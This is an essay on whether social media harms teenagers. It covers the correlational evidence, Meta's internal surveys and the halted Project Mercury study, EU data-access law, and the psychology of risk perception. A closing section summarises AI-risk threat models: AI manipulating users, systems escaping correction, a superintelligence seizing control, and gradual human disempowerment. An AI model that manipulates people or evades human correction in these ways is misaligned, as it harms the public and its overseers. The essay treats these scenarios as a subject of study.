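American teenagers' mental health has worsened since about 2012, with more depression, self-harm and suicide. The psychologist Jean Twenge argued in 2017 that smartphones and social media were a major cause, and Haidt made a similar case in his 2024 book *The Anxious Generation*. The psychologists Amy Orben, Andrew Przybylski and Candice Odgers have been prominent sceptics of this explanation.

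In 2019, Orben and Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use accounted for 0.4% of the variation in wellbeing. Platformer's *What a big study of teens says about social media* notes that eating potatoes accounts for about as much. Twenge and Haidt replied that this average mixes boys with girls, television with Instagram, and depression with much broader measures. They found much larger associations between social media use and symptoms of anxiety and depression among girls. Haidt and Rausch raise the same objection to a meta-analysis of 226 studies, in which the correlation with overall wellbeing was 0.01 but the correlations with depression and anxiety were 0.13 and 0.18.

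Much of this dispute is about how to describe a weak correlation. Suppose social media use and depressive symptoms both follow a bell curve, their correlation is 0.15, and 10% of teenagers exceed the clinical cut-off for depression. Social media use then accounts for only about 2% of the variation in symptoms (0.15 squared). But 14% of teenagers whose use is 1.5 standard deviations above average exceed the cut-off, compared with 6% of those whose use is 1.5 standard deviations below. A sceptic can therefore truthfully say that social media use leaves 98% of the variation unexplained, and Haidt can truthfully say that heavy users are more than twice as likely to be depressed as light users. In a real sample of 10,904 British 14-year-olds, those who spent five or more hours a day on social media were about twice as likely to meet the criteria for depression as those who spent less than one.

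Neither description shows what causes the association. Odgers wrote in *Nature* in 2024 that studies following young people over time suggest that those who already have problems use social media more, or differently. Haidt and Rausch replied that the studies she cited don't support this, and pointed to others in which heavy use came first, including one of 6,595 Americans aged 12 to 15. Since then, Cheng, Panayiotou and colleagues at the University of Manchester have followed about 25,000 pupils aged 11 to 14 and found no evidence that heavier use led to more anxiety or depression a year later.

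It isn't clear that more studies of this kind would help. Allcott and colleagues tried the usual non-experimental methods on their own 2020 data, including following the same people over time. The estimates were biased in unpredictable directions compared with the experimental results, and sometimes had the wrong sign. The literature is also already large. When Mansfield and co-authors (2025) searched for reviews on technology and young people's mental health published since 2020, they got 3,403 results.

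In their 2026 chapter, Haidt and Rausch separate the question of whether social media is safe for teenagers from the question of whether it caused the decline in mental health. They think the evidence that it is unsafe is now overwhelming, and that this evidence makes a large role in the decline plausible but doesn't prove it. Their case for safety measures includes average effects as well as harms that a mood survey might barely register, such as sexual extortion. Snapchat was receiving about 10,000 reports of sexual extortion a month in 2022. Such harms can be severe for a small number of teenagers even when the average effect is close to zero.

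They also estimate that two weeks of reduced use would cut clinical depression among young adults by about a third. They take a wellbeing scale with an average of 51 and a standard deviation of 7, treat scores below 41 as probable depression, and raise everyone's score by 0.22 SD. The share below 41 falls from 7.7% to 5.0%. The arithmetic is right, but the result depends almost entirely on the size of the increase. If scores rise by 0.060 SD, as in the Facebook experiment, the share falls only to 6.8%, a reduction of about a ninth.

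Haidt and Rausch ask readers to decide on the balance of probabilities, because they think little is lost if children wait until 16 to open an account. In surveys by the Pew Research Center, 74% of American teenagers said social media makes them feel more connected to their friends' lives, and 52% said it makes them feel more accepted or supported. A quarter of the girls said it harms their mental health. The reported benefits bear on how much children would lose by waiting, though Haidt and Rausch argue that they have no more bearing on safety than teenagers' enjoyment of alcohol would.

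There is less evidence on what would help. The funder of The Prudence Trust's *Smartphone and Social Media Interventions* (2026), a review led by Orben, describes many of the proposed remedies as "unevenly evidenced". In July 2026 the British government published Savanta's *Social Media Intervention Research 2026* (2026), which tested three restrictions on teenagers aged 13 to 17. According to ICT Business' *UK Teens See Wellbeing Benefits from Social Media Restrictions*, 309 households tried a 15-minute daily limit per app, an overnight curfew or the removal of selected apps for a month. Teenagers in all three groups reported better sleep and concentration. The study was qualitative, so it can suggest what families notice but can't measure how large the effects are.

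### Ranking, years of use and everyone leaving at once

None of these studies isolates the effect of ranking a feed by engagement. If leaving Facebook improves mood by 0.06 SD and ranking causes a third of the harm, changing only the ranking would improve mood by 0.02 SD. An experiment would need almost 40,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that. The six-month ranking experiment in which Stray and colleagues found no effect on wellbeing had 9,386 participants in total, so it could easily have missed an effect that small.

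Another gap is that trials typically measure what happens when people quit for a few weeks, usually after years of use, while the argument about teenagers concerns what happens when children join and stay for years (Felton, 2026, *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*). A girl who has learned to compare herself with influencers may keep doing it after she deletes the app, and a short trial would then miss that part of the harm. The benefits of quitting could also fade as people get used to it, and a short trial would then overstate them.

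Age may also matter. Orben and colleagues reported in 2022 that the link between social media use and lower wellbeing was strongest at ages 11 to 13 for girls and 14 to 15 for boys. Haidt and Rausch cite this finding, which comes from one of their critics, to argue that trials on adults understate the harm.

Felton's main point is about scale. A trial usually compares someone who leaves with someone who stays, while almost everyone around them stays in both cases. Critics of social media want to know what would happen if everyone left:

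effect of leaving alone = distress when only you are off − distress when everyone is on

effect of everyone leaving = distress when everyone is off − distress when everyone is on

The effect of one student leaving a platform could differ a great deal from the effect of everyone leaving. Suppose that using the platform adds 0.10 SD to a student's distress, and that her friends' use adds another 0.05 SD because they show her posts or pass on their own anxiety. Suppose also that being the only one off it would add 0.06 SD through lost company. If she leaves alone, her distress falls by 0.10 − 0.06 = 0.04 SD. If everyone leaves, it falls by 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15 SD, almost four times as much. These numbers are invented, and others would shrink the gap or reverse it. Felton claims only that small effects in trials are weak evidence against a large harm, not that the harm is large.

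The college study by Braghieri and colleagues is the best available check on the effects of other people's use, because Facebook reached about 85% of students at each college and the estimate includes effects on those who never joined. That estimate, 0.085 SD, is about the same as the effect in the 2018 experiment of leaving Facebook while others stayed. For depression, the estimates were 0.07 SD in the college study and 0.09 SD in the 2018 experiment. This suggests that the effects of other people's use may be modest, although a website that students visited on computers in 2005 is a poor proxy for apps that teenagers carry everywhere.

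Studies of broadband also measure effects across whole communities. Haidt and Rausch cite research from Germany, Italy, Spain and the United States in which mental health got worse after fast internet arrived, especially among young women. They found one American study in which mental health improved, which the researchers attribute mainly to a stronger local economy. Broadband brought games, pornography and online shopping as well as social media, so these studies can't show which of them caused the harm.

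A trial in Bradford, in northern England, should come closer to answering Felton's question for teenagers. Bradford Institute for Health Research's *Bradford will be the site of the world’s first major trial* describes a plan to study 4,000 pupils aged 12 to 15, some of whom will have an app that caps their daily social media use for six weeks, starting in autumn 2026. Orben is one of the trial's leaders, and ISRCTN's *The In Real Life (IRL) Trial* lists anxiety as the main outcome. The trial assigns the app to groups of pupils instead of individuals, so many of a pupil's friends should face the same limit.

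## What is measured and who sees it

The researchers in Bradford have to recruit thousands of pupils and put an app on their phones to learn something that Meta or TikTok could find out more easily with their own records and tests. Meta, at least, has monitored the harm to wellbeing, though critics sometimes claim that nobody does. It has asked hundreds of thousands of people how its apps affect them, but only irregularly, and the public learned most of the results from leaks and lawsuits.

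Engagement gets much steadier attention. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Facebook, testified in August 2026 in four US states' trial against Meta. He said that performance reviews and pay for Meta staff who worked on user-facing products depended mostly on how many people used those products and for how long (Ortutay, 2026, *Instagram took ‘don’t ask, don’t tell’ approach to kids, former engineer testifies*). Béjar left in 2021 and was a witness for the states, but his account fits how Meta reports its results to investors.

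### Instagram's survey of bad experiences

Béjar consulted for Instagram's wellbeing team from 2019 to 2021. In the summer of 2021 Instagram ran its Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework survey, which staff called BEEF. It asked a random sample of users about 22 problems, including bullying, unwanted sexual advances and feeling worse about themselves because of other people's posts. The results are in slides by Meta (2024) that became public as a court exhibit.

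About 51.6% of people reported at least one problem in the previous seven days. As a measure of harm this is too high, because the list included app crashes and seeing too many advertisements. As a count of problems it is too low, because each person answered questions about only five of the 22, chosen at random. If having one problem made no difference to the chance of having another, the share with at least one of the 22 would be:

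1 − (1 − 0.516)^(22 ÷ 5) = 96%

The true share is probably lower, since problems tend to cluster in the same people.

Answers to individual questions are more informative. Among 13- to 15-year-olds, 27.4% of girls and 14.6% of boys said that other people's posts had made them feel worse about themselves in the past week. This age group had the highest rate for eight of the 22 problems.

Instagram linked people's survey answers to its records of their time on the app, number of sessions and views of content it associated with negative experiences. It also surveyed a holdout group that had not received the safety and wellbeing teams' changes in the first half of 2021. The sample was large enough to detect a difference of one percentage point. Compared with the holdout, fewer people on the normal version reported disturbing violent images or trouble posting, but more reported concerns about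 data privacy. The groups did not differ significantly on the other problems compared, so six months of work had made little difference that users noticed. The comparison does not measure how many of the problems came from the ranking, because both groups had a ranked feed.

Shortly before he left, Béjar emailed the findings to Mark Zuckerberg and other senior executives. According to NPR's *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta* (2026), he told the jury that the company's culture made it "practically impossible" to release features that dealt with such problems. Meta denies putting profit ahead of safety. Its lawyer got Béjar to agree that his colleagues were well qualified and had not solved any of the risks he worked on, apparently to show how hard the problems are.

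Béjar had also argued that Meta's public statistics were misleading because they counted only posts that broke its rules, and reported very few of those. A comment that makes a 13-year-old miserable may not break any rule. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, pointed out that the survey hadn't precisely defined an unwanted advance. That is a fair objection to comparing its results with other surveys, but it matters less for tracking answers to the same question over time, the survey's stated purpose.

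### Problematic use

Meta's researchers used the term "problematic use" for something close to what other people call addiction. To qualify, someone had to feel guilty or out of control about their Facebook use, and also say that it harmed their sleep, parenting, relationships or productivity. Both had to happen "very often" or "all the time".

Several results appear in *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a brief by lawyers for American school districts that are suing Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube. The brief gives one side's account, since the lawyers chose what to quote from internal documents that were not public when they filed it.

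| Year | People surveyed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 20,000 Facebook users in the US | 3.1% had severe problematic use and 55% mild |
| 2019 | 42,000 people in several countries | 12.5% had problematic use |
| 2023 | US teenagers, in a study designed to follow 4,000 | 37% often used Instagram without paying attention to how much, and 28% had trouble controlling their use |
| 2023 | 30,000 teenagers and 30,000 adults in 12 countries | Among young people on Instagram, the same two figures were nearly 40% and 20% |

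Facebook had about 2.5 billion monthly users in 2019, so 12.5% of them would be more than 300 million people. The figure rose from 3.1% to 12.5% in a year, but Meta had rewritten the questions and added other countries. The rise therefore shows how much the answer depends on the questions, and doesn't mean that the problem quadrupled.

Meta published the 2018 research with 3.1% as an upper bound for the United States. The plaintiffs call this figure false because it leaves out the 55% with mild problems. Meta could reasonably have decided that mild problems shouldn't count. But the 2019 survey, which followed the usual format of mental health questionnaires, gave a figure four times as high, and the plaintiffs say Meta never published it. Readers who had only the 2018 study would have thought the problem much rarer than Meta's later research suggested.

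Someone who sleeps badly may wrongly blame Facebook, but some staff saw a connection between problems like this and the company's targets. In 2020 a senior data scientist with a doctorate in neuroscience wrote, "I worry that driving sessions incentivizes us to make our product more addictive."

### Project Mercury

In late 2019 Meta worked with the survey company Nielsen to design Project Mercury, an experiment that could have tested whether people were right to blame Facebook. The planned month-long deactivation study of Facebook and Instagram would combine surveys with Meta's own records and data from participants' phones.

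In a 2020 pilot, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Meta then ended the project without publishing the result. Internally, it attributed the finding to the "existing media narrative" about the company. Some staff disagreed, including a researcher who wrote that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. Nick Clegg, a senior executive, asked whether media coverage could explain the whole effect. Another employee worried that Meta would look like a tobacco company hiding what it knew about cigarettes.

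Stone responded that Meta stopped the study because its method was flawed, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). In a fuller explanation quoted in Firstpost's *What was Project Mercury that Meta quietly shut down* (2025), he wrote that people who already believed Facebook was bad for them felt better when they stopped using it, and that this "doesn't show anything about the actual effect of using the platform".

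The objection has some force. People know whether they have quit Facebook, and even with random assignment, those who expect to feel better may report that they do. But every deactivation study has this problem, including published academic ones, and "doesn't show anything" overstates it. Meta could also have tested the explanation by asking people beforehand what they expected. If only those who expected to benefit had felt better, Stone's reading would be much stronger.

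Allcott and colleagues had already reported a result similar to the pilot's in 2019. Meta also continued to study deactivation, and around the same time was working with academics on the much larger experiment before the 2020 election. This is evidence against the idea that Meta simply suppressed such research, though the larger experiment's results did not appear until 2025. In the meantime, the public lacked a month-long study that would have included Instagram.

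The plaintiffs also accuse Meta of lying to Congress. In December 2020 the Senate asked whether Facebook could determine if increased use among teenage girls had any correlation with signs of depression or anxiety, and Facebook answered no. Mercury's pilot doesn't directly contradict this, since the finding the plaintiffs quote is about Facebook users in general. But it is hard to accept that the company couldn't have found out. Seven months later, the BEEF survey matched the answers of users as young as 13 to their time on Instagram, and adding a few questions about depression would have let the company measure the correlation the Senate asked about.

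Leaks may have made such research rarer or more guarded. Jason Sattizahn, a former Meta researcher who worked on virtual reality, told the Senate that company lawyers reviewed sensitive research at every stage. In *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn* (2025), he writes that after Frances Haugen's disclosures in 2021, the lawyers edited the results of nearly every report he published internally. He says they also blocked some studies because it would be "risky" for Meta to have the data. Meta says its lawyers never edit results, and that it has approved almost 180 studies of safety and wellbeing in virtual reality since 2022. That number could be accurate even if Sattizahn is right, because his complaint is about what the lawyers allowed the studies to find.

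### What outsiders can collect

For years, researchers outside the companies relied on two main sources of data. Meta's CrowdTangle tool showed how public posts spread on Facebook and Instagram. Meta closed it in August 2024 and offered approved researchers its Content Library instead, which most journalists can't use. Until 2023, Twitter let academics download 10 million tweets a month for free. After that, its cheapest plan for that many tweets cost about $42,000 a month.

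These losses did more damage to research on misinformation than to research on wellbeing, because neither source had ever shown which posts a particular person saw or how that person felt afterwards.

Researchers who need that information have to get it from users. Browser extensions can record a feed and even rearrange it, which is how Piccardi and colleagues changed what people saw on X. But extensions work on computers, and most people use social media on phones. Data donation avoids this limit. European law entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds about them, and they can pass it on to researchers. TikTok's file, for example, lists the videos someone has watched and when. Other researchers pay a panel of people to answer surveys and let software track their browsing, as in the study of 1,181 Americans' use of YouTube.

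All three methods depend on volunteers, who may not be typical users, and samples rarely exceed a few thousand people. Companies can also obstruct the research. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers whose browser extension collected the political advertisements shown to volunteers. Surveys that use no platform data, such as the Pew Research Center's 2025 survey of 1,458 American teenagers, are easier to run, but they can't link people's answers to what they saw in their feeds.

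Researchers who work with a company get better data but have less independence. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) said that the company had no power to restrict the findings of the 2020 election studies. The project's independent observer, Michael Wagner, judged the work rigorous, but Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* reports that he also thought Meta "set the agenda in ways that affected the overall independence of the researchers".

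### Risk assessment and data access in the EU

The European Union's Digital Services Act tries to make access a legal duty. Its strictest rules apply to platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. At least once a year, each must assess the serious risks its service creates, including risks to mental wellbeing, and how its recommender system contributes to them. It must also pay for an independent annual audit and publish reports on the risk assessment and the audit, although it can remove confidential material.

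A company can write the required assessment and still leave out the most relevant data. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (European Commission, February 2026) reports that TikTok's assessment appeared to have disregarded how much time minors spend on the app at night and how often users open it, both of which TikTok records automatically. The finding was preliminary, and the Commission reached it after examining internal data and documents that the public can't see. An auditor whom the company hires and pays may be less inclined to challenge such omissions. If nobody has surveyed users about their wellbeing, even a strict auditor has no survey results to check.

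One of the two routes the law gives researchers to data covers information that is already public on the platform, such as posts and view counts. Researchers apply to the company itself for this data. The Weizenbaum Institute, a German research centre, found that companies stalled requests and supplied poor data in the first year. In a tracker based on researchers' own reports, X rejected about three quarters of applications, while TikTok approved about three quarters.

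Too Long Didn't Read's *Big Tech Accused of Stonewalling European Social Media Researchers* describes how Democracy Reporting International asked X for data before Germany's 2025 election and sued when X refused. A court ruled that X should have granted access, but X refused again before Hungary's election, and the group had to win a second case on appeal. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

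The other route matters more for wellbeing because it can give access to private data, such as a person's history of recommendations. National regulators decide who qualifies, and many requests go to Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán because several large platforms have their European headquarters there. Applicants must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect personal data and belong to a research institution (European Commission, 2025). According to RPC's *Enhanced access to platform data under new rules* (2026), they can study effects on mental health, among other subjects.

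This route opened on 29 October 2025. By 20 May 2026 researchers had filed almost 50 requests, and none had received any data (Brandstätter, 2026, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*). To help later applicants, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe the rejection of their own request in *If at first you don't succeed*. Seven months is too soon to call a new legal procedure a failure, although an ordinary A/B test would have been over in two weeks.

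Even successful applicants will mostly receive data that companies already hold. They could ask volunteers how they feel and match the answers to their feeds, but the law doesn't let them change the ranking for a random group to measure the effect.

### The auditor in Meta's settlement

The trial at which Béjar testified ended early when Meta agreed on 26 August 2026 to settle with nearly all the US states. Meta would pay up to $17 billion and restrict teenagers' use of its apps, but it admitted no wrongdoing. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) describes the terms, which included an independent auditor and were subject to court approval.

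Under the EU's rules a company can choose its own auditor, but a committee of up to six attorneys general must approve Meta's choice of this one. Bansal and Hendrix report that the auditor would have access to Meta's staff, systems, raw data and internal communications, and could take concerns directly to the committee. If the auditor found a material weakness, Meta would have to draw up a plan to correct it, but other recommendations would be "non-binding".

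Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit that works on platform safety, welcomed the independent check but objected that the states will apparently have to keep the auditor's reports confidential, so the public is unlikely to see the data. Some secrecy is reasonable when an auditor can read staff messages and records about children. It is harder to justify for aggregate figures, such as the share of teenagers who still use Instagram after midnight.

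Publishing the reports would not fully solve the problem, because the auditor's job is to check whether Meta carries out the terms. Meta could block the app every night as agreed without anyone learning whether teenagers slept more or moved to another app.

### What adequate monitoring would need

Instagram's BEEF survey in 2021 came close to a good system for monitoring wellbeing. It linked people's answers to their activity, included a holdout group and was meant to run every six months. It would also need to ask standard questions about mood, sleep and satisfaction with life, and to follow the same people over time. Surveys inside the app miss anyone who has quit, so the company would have to reach some people by email or text message.

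The holdout would have to test the ranking itself. A platform could give a random group a feed with much less weight on predicted engagement and keep it that way for a year or more. Meta has enough users to detect even a very small effect this way. A holdout of scattered individuals would still miss harm that spreads between friends, so some tests should change the feed for whole towns or schools.

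Outside researchers would need to analyse the results and publish them on a fixed schedule, whatever they showed. Meta has tried part of this in a pilot described in its *Other research tools and data catalogue*. Selected researchers can use a secure environment to study Instagram data from consenting participants, and Meta doesn't pick the researchers or influence their questions. However, the pilot has no long-term control group, and Meta can end it at any time.

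Publishing research is risky for companies because people can misread a figure like the one in three teenage girls on Instagram's slide. Releasing the questions, sample sizes and full results together would prevent some misreadings. But if the law only required companies to publish research they had chosen to do, their safest choice would be to stop doing it. The law would therefore have to require the surveys as well.

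## Why gradual harm draws less attention than catastrophe

Legislators are unlikely to make companies survey their users unless voters or campaigners press for it, and people seldom campaign against a harm they can't see. Psychologists and political scientists have proposed several reasons why a small harm to a billion people gets less attention than a single disaster. Their evidence mostly comes from other subjects, such as nuclear power and the weather, and may not apply to social media, which has been in the news for years.

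### Dread

In the late 1970s the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues began asking people to rate the risks of hazards such as nuclear power, handguns and bicycles. The ratings depended much more on how a hazard seemed to people than on its death rate. Slovic found that these impressions fell into two main groups. The first, which he called "dread", was whether the hazard seems uncontrollable, involuntary, fatal, able to kill many people at once or dangerous to future generations. The second was whether it seems unknown, meaning new, invisible, slow to take effect or poorly understood by scientists. The more people dreaded a hazard, the more they wanted the government to regulate it.

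People also misjudge how many deaths different hazards cause. In a 1978 study, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues asked people to estimate the frequency of 41 causes of death. Participants thought accidents killed about as many people as disease, but disease killed about 15 times as many. Nieman Reports' *Understanding Factors of Risk Perception* gives the example of plane crashes, which frighten people more than heart disease, although heart disease kills hundreds of thousands more people. Deaths from heart disease happen one at a time and in different places.

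A feed hardly seems dreadful by this standard, because people open it voluntarily many times a day and can close it. But its effects are slow and invisible, and scientists disagree about them, which should make people more afraid according to Slovic's theory. The theory's prediction for feeds is therefore mixed, while a machine that escapes human control would score high on both counts.

Public reactions also depend on how news of a risk spreads. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) tried to explain why risks that experts consider minor can cause great public concern. They argued that social and cultural processes, as well as individual psychology, can strengthen or weaken the response to a hazard. In Instagram's research, for example, the slide about one in three teenage girls became famous, while a later, much larger survey that provided better evidence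 never became as well known.

### Named victims

People may also respond more strongly to one person they can picture than to a statistic. In an experiment that Small, Loewenstein and Slovic published in 2007, people who had just earned $5 could give some of it to a charity. On average, they gave $2.38 after reading about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, $1.14 after reading statistics about millions of hungry Africans, and $1.43 after reading both. Adding the statistics therefore seemed to reduce sympathy for the girl.

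Psychologists call this the identifiable victim effect, and the evidence for it is weaker than its fame suggests. Lee and Feeley pooled the available studies in 2016 and found a correlation of only 0.05, or a difference of about 0.1 standard deviations. In 2023, Maier, Wong and Feldman repeated the Rokia experiment with about 1,000 people and found no effect, although the donations were hypothetical. Even if the effect is real, experiments on donations are weak evidence of how editors choose front-page stories or how legislators respond to them.

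### Getting used to slow change

People judge whether something is abnormal by comparing it with what they are used to. If conditions get worse slowly, what they are used to changes too. The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described this in 1995 as a shifting baseline. He argued that each generation of scientists took the fish stocks at the start of their own careers as normal, and so underestimated how far the stocks had already declined.

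In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) measured how quickly people's sense of normal temperatures can change. They collected 2.18 billion tweets posted in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016 and counted how many mentioned the weather in each county each week. They compared these counts with how far each week's temperature was from the county's 1981–1990 average for that week of the year.

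People tweeted more about the weather when it was unusually cold in a cold season, or unusually hot in a hot and humid one. But in places where the same unusual cold had recurred for more than five years, people no longer remarked on it. This suggested that people based their idea of normal weather on what they had experienced two to eight years earlier, especially two to four.

People had apparently stopped commenting on the weather even though it still bothered them. To check whether they had adapted, the researchers measured the mood of tweets that didn't mention the weather. Extreme temperatures made these tweets more negative, and this effect remained after five to ten years of exposure.

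If a baseline is an average of past years, it hides most of a steady change:

perceived change = change per year × average age of the baseline

Suppose that the time people spend on feeds rises by 4 minutes a day every year, and that they compare it with a baseline, their average use from two to eight years earlier. After 15 years they spend an hour a day more than at the start, but the increase feels like only 20 minutes because the baseline is, on average, five years old. It felt the same after eight years and will after 30. Moore and colleagues applied their own estimate of the baseline to high-emissions climate projections. Although the United States warms throughout the century in these projections, about a quarter of years would seem cooler than people expected.

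The results for heat were less precise than those for cold and depended on looking only at humid places. As Popular Science's *Like a boiling frog, humans quickly normalize extreme temperatures* reports, the study also doesn't show whether people who stop remarking on the weather change their minds about the climate. The findings may not apply to feeds, because people may adapt to a feed better than to a heatwave. Still, a teenager who has had a phone since the age of ten hasn't experienced adolescence without one and so can't compare the two.

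How researchers present a slow change affects whether people notice it. Liu, Snell and colleagues, in *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025), told 799 people about a fictional town with cold winters. Some saw a graph of the average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019. Others saw a graph showing only whether the town's lake had frozen each year. The researchers matched the strength of the two trends.

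People who saw the lake graph rated the impact of climate change at 7.5 out of 10, compared with 6.6 for those who saw temperatures, a difference of 0.40 standard deviations. They also thought the temperature had changed more, although they hadn't seen any temperatures. Data from five real lakes gave a similar result.

The likely reason is that yes-or-no data seem to contain a sudden break. In a further experiment with 398 people, 73% of those who saw the lake graph thought the pattern had changed at a particular point, compared with 56% of those who saw temperatures. Neither graph contained such a point. People who thought they saw one also rated the impact of climate change higher.

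Researchers face a similar choice when reporting statistics about wellbeing. They can say that a platform raises the average depression score by a fraction of a point, or that it pushes nine million people per billion over a clinical cut-off, and both can describe the same shift. Liu and colleagues recommend yes-or-no displays to convey urgency without giving up accuracy. But if the display works by making people see a sudden change that didn't happen, it introduces a new error in correcting the old one.

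### Dispersed costs and short-lived attention

Even people who notice a harm may do nothing about it. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that large groups with a small stake each tend to lose to small groups with a large stake each. A member of a group has a selfish reason to pay for a campaign only if:

member's share of the benefit × total benefit > cost of the campaign

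Allcott and colleagues estimated that self-control problems with social media cost American users about $20 billion a year, or roughly $80 each. If a $10 million campaign could win a law that eliminated this loss, users as a group would gain far more than the campaign cost, but each would gain only $80 a year, whether or not they had contributed. A law that cut Meta's advertising revenue by 1% would cost the company about $590 million a quarter, so Meta would have good reason to spend $10 million opposing it, even with only a small chance of success.

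Olson's reasoning helps explain why people tolerate diffuse harm, but not why catastrophe gets more attention. By that reasoning, we would expect people to neglect both problems, because protection from extinction is also a benefit that everyone shares and nobody can sell, and the people who would gain most from it include future generations, who can't lobby.

Dispersed groups can also find someone to act for them. Politicians win votes by taking up such causes, and lawyers can combine thousands of small claims into a single case. Attorneys general obtained up to $17 billion from Meta without waiting for its users to organise.

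In a 1972 essay on environmental politics, the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" to explain why attention fades even after people have noticed a problem. A dramatic event alarms the public and makes people eager for a solution. They then lose interest as they realise how much the solution would cost and how many of them benefit from the present arrangement. Downs thought this happened most to problems that harm a minority, arise from something that benefits many others, and are not exciting in themselves.

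Social media fits that description, but interest in it has kept returning. Frances Haugen's disclosures made headlines in 2021, as did Jonathan Haidt's book in 2024 and the trials in 2026. Downs allowed for this to some extent. He expected an issue that had been through the cycle to keep more attention than it had before, partly because governments would have created institutions to deal with it. The EU's data-access rules are an example, since they stay in force even when press coverage fades.

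### What incident databases leave out

Since 2020 the AI Incident Database has collected reports, mostly from the news, of events in which AI systems allegedly harmed people, property or the environment, or nearly did. Some involve recommender systems, including the first entry, which concerns disturbing videos recommended by YouTube's app for children. But a report has to describe a specific event, and a journalist can't cover a slight fall in average wellbeing as one.

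Collecting more reports wouldn't solve this. Suppose that a platform raises the share of its users with probable depression from 10% to 10.9%. The share of those cases that the platform caused is:

(new rate − old rate) ÷ new rate = (10.9 − 10) ÷ 10.9 = 8%

If the platform adds nine million cases of depression per billion users to the 100 million that would have occurred anyway, and nothing else distinguishes the users, there is about an 8% chance that any one depressed user would have been well without it. A database that accepts only cases in which AI was probably the cause would therefore include none of the nine million. If it accepted every case in which someone blamed the platform, researchers couldn't tell the extra cases from the rest. The platform would have to more than double the rate of depression to be the more likely cause in a typical case.

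Public health has the same difficulty with air pollution, which doctors almost never write on a death certificate. A British coroner first named it as a cause in 2020. Epidemiologists instead estimate the deaths it causes by comparing whole populations exposed to different levels of it. The equivalent for feeds is a long-term holdout with regular surveys, which only the companies can run at full scale.

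Incident databases are useful for harms that a person can trace, such as a chatbot that encourages self-harm. But anyone who ranks the dangers of AI by counting entries will underrate diffuse harms.

### Gradual routes to catastrophe

Many people who study catastrophic risk from AI picture a single turning point. In a book on existential risk, the philosopher Toby Ord describes an existential catastrophe, which is human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential, as "a single decisive event". If safety research is about preventing that event, the slow effects of a feed fall outside it. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) observes that people often define AI safety as mainly or only about catastrophic harm, and argues against drawing a sharp line between catastrophic risks and others.

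Several researchers have described how slow harm could itself end in catastrophe. In a 2019 post, *What failure looks like*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argues that machine learning is much better at pursuing goals people can easily measure than goals they can't. He expects the gap to grow, so that companies deliver more profit while manipulating their customers, and governments reduce reported crime by discouraging complaints. For a while, he thinks, people will notice these failures and replace the measures with better ones, but eventually the systems may become too complicated for anyone to correct. There may never be a moment when people agree that things have gone wrong.

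The early stages of this story closely resemble the history of feeds. YouTube replaced clicks with watch time, and Facebook stopped rewarding angry reactions. Christiano also lists reported life satisfaction as an easy substitute for the harder goal of helping someone live a good life, which is a warning for people who want to improve feeds with surveys. A system that optimised hard enough for survey answers might learn to get good answers from people whose lives were no better.

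Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, states the contrast more formally. The decisive hypothesis is that the risk from AI comes from abrupt, large-scale events, such as a superintelligent system seizing control. The accumulative hypothesis is that many smaller disruptions weaken society over time until some shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. She compares this to the way individually minor greenhouse gas emissions add up to a significant total.

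Kasirzadeh's example is set in 2040. AI assistants inside recommender systems manipulate people, deepfakes have ruined public debate, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then a cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, and people who no longer trust their governments or one another can't organise a response. Kasirzadeh argues that separate frameworks for social and existential risks can let such problems build up unnoticed. She responds to the objection that her model is too complex to predict anything by saying that the complexity is real and is a reason to monitor it.

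The accumulative hypothesis gives people who worry about catastrophe a limited reason to care about feeds. Feeds matter in this scenario because manipulation and distrust make society fragile. The scenario doesn't depend on people being slightly more anxious, and that harm wouldn't count as an existential risk if no collapse followed. It also requires a final, dramatic disaster. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) similarly examines how existing systems could worsen other existential risks.

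*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a catastrophe in which people could eventually lose all influence over their future without any hostile act by a machine. The paper argues that economies, cultures and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over these roles, that dependence weakens and institutions can drift away from what people want. Anyone who resists handing these roles to AI will lose out to competitors who don't.

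Kulveit and colleagues cite feeds as an early sign. They write that A/B testing and recommendation algorithms have already made content more addictive, and they expect more capable AI to find human weaknesses faster than societies can learn to guard against them. This supports their argument that AI will pursue existing incentives more effectively, but not the part about dependence on people. A platform that drove its users away would still fail, because feeds need people to post and watch, and advertisers need customers with money.

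Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both accounts show society sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition. They include the feedback that makes each problem worse but leave out the feedback that might correct it, such as protest, regulation and people refusing to use a technology. Social media provides evidence for both sides. Opposition did appear, and it forced Meta to change its products for teenagers. But more than eight years passed between Facebook's switch to "meaningful social interactions" and Meta's settlement with the states, and opponents of a faster technology might not have that long.

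### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harms?

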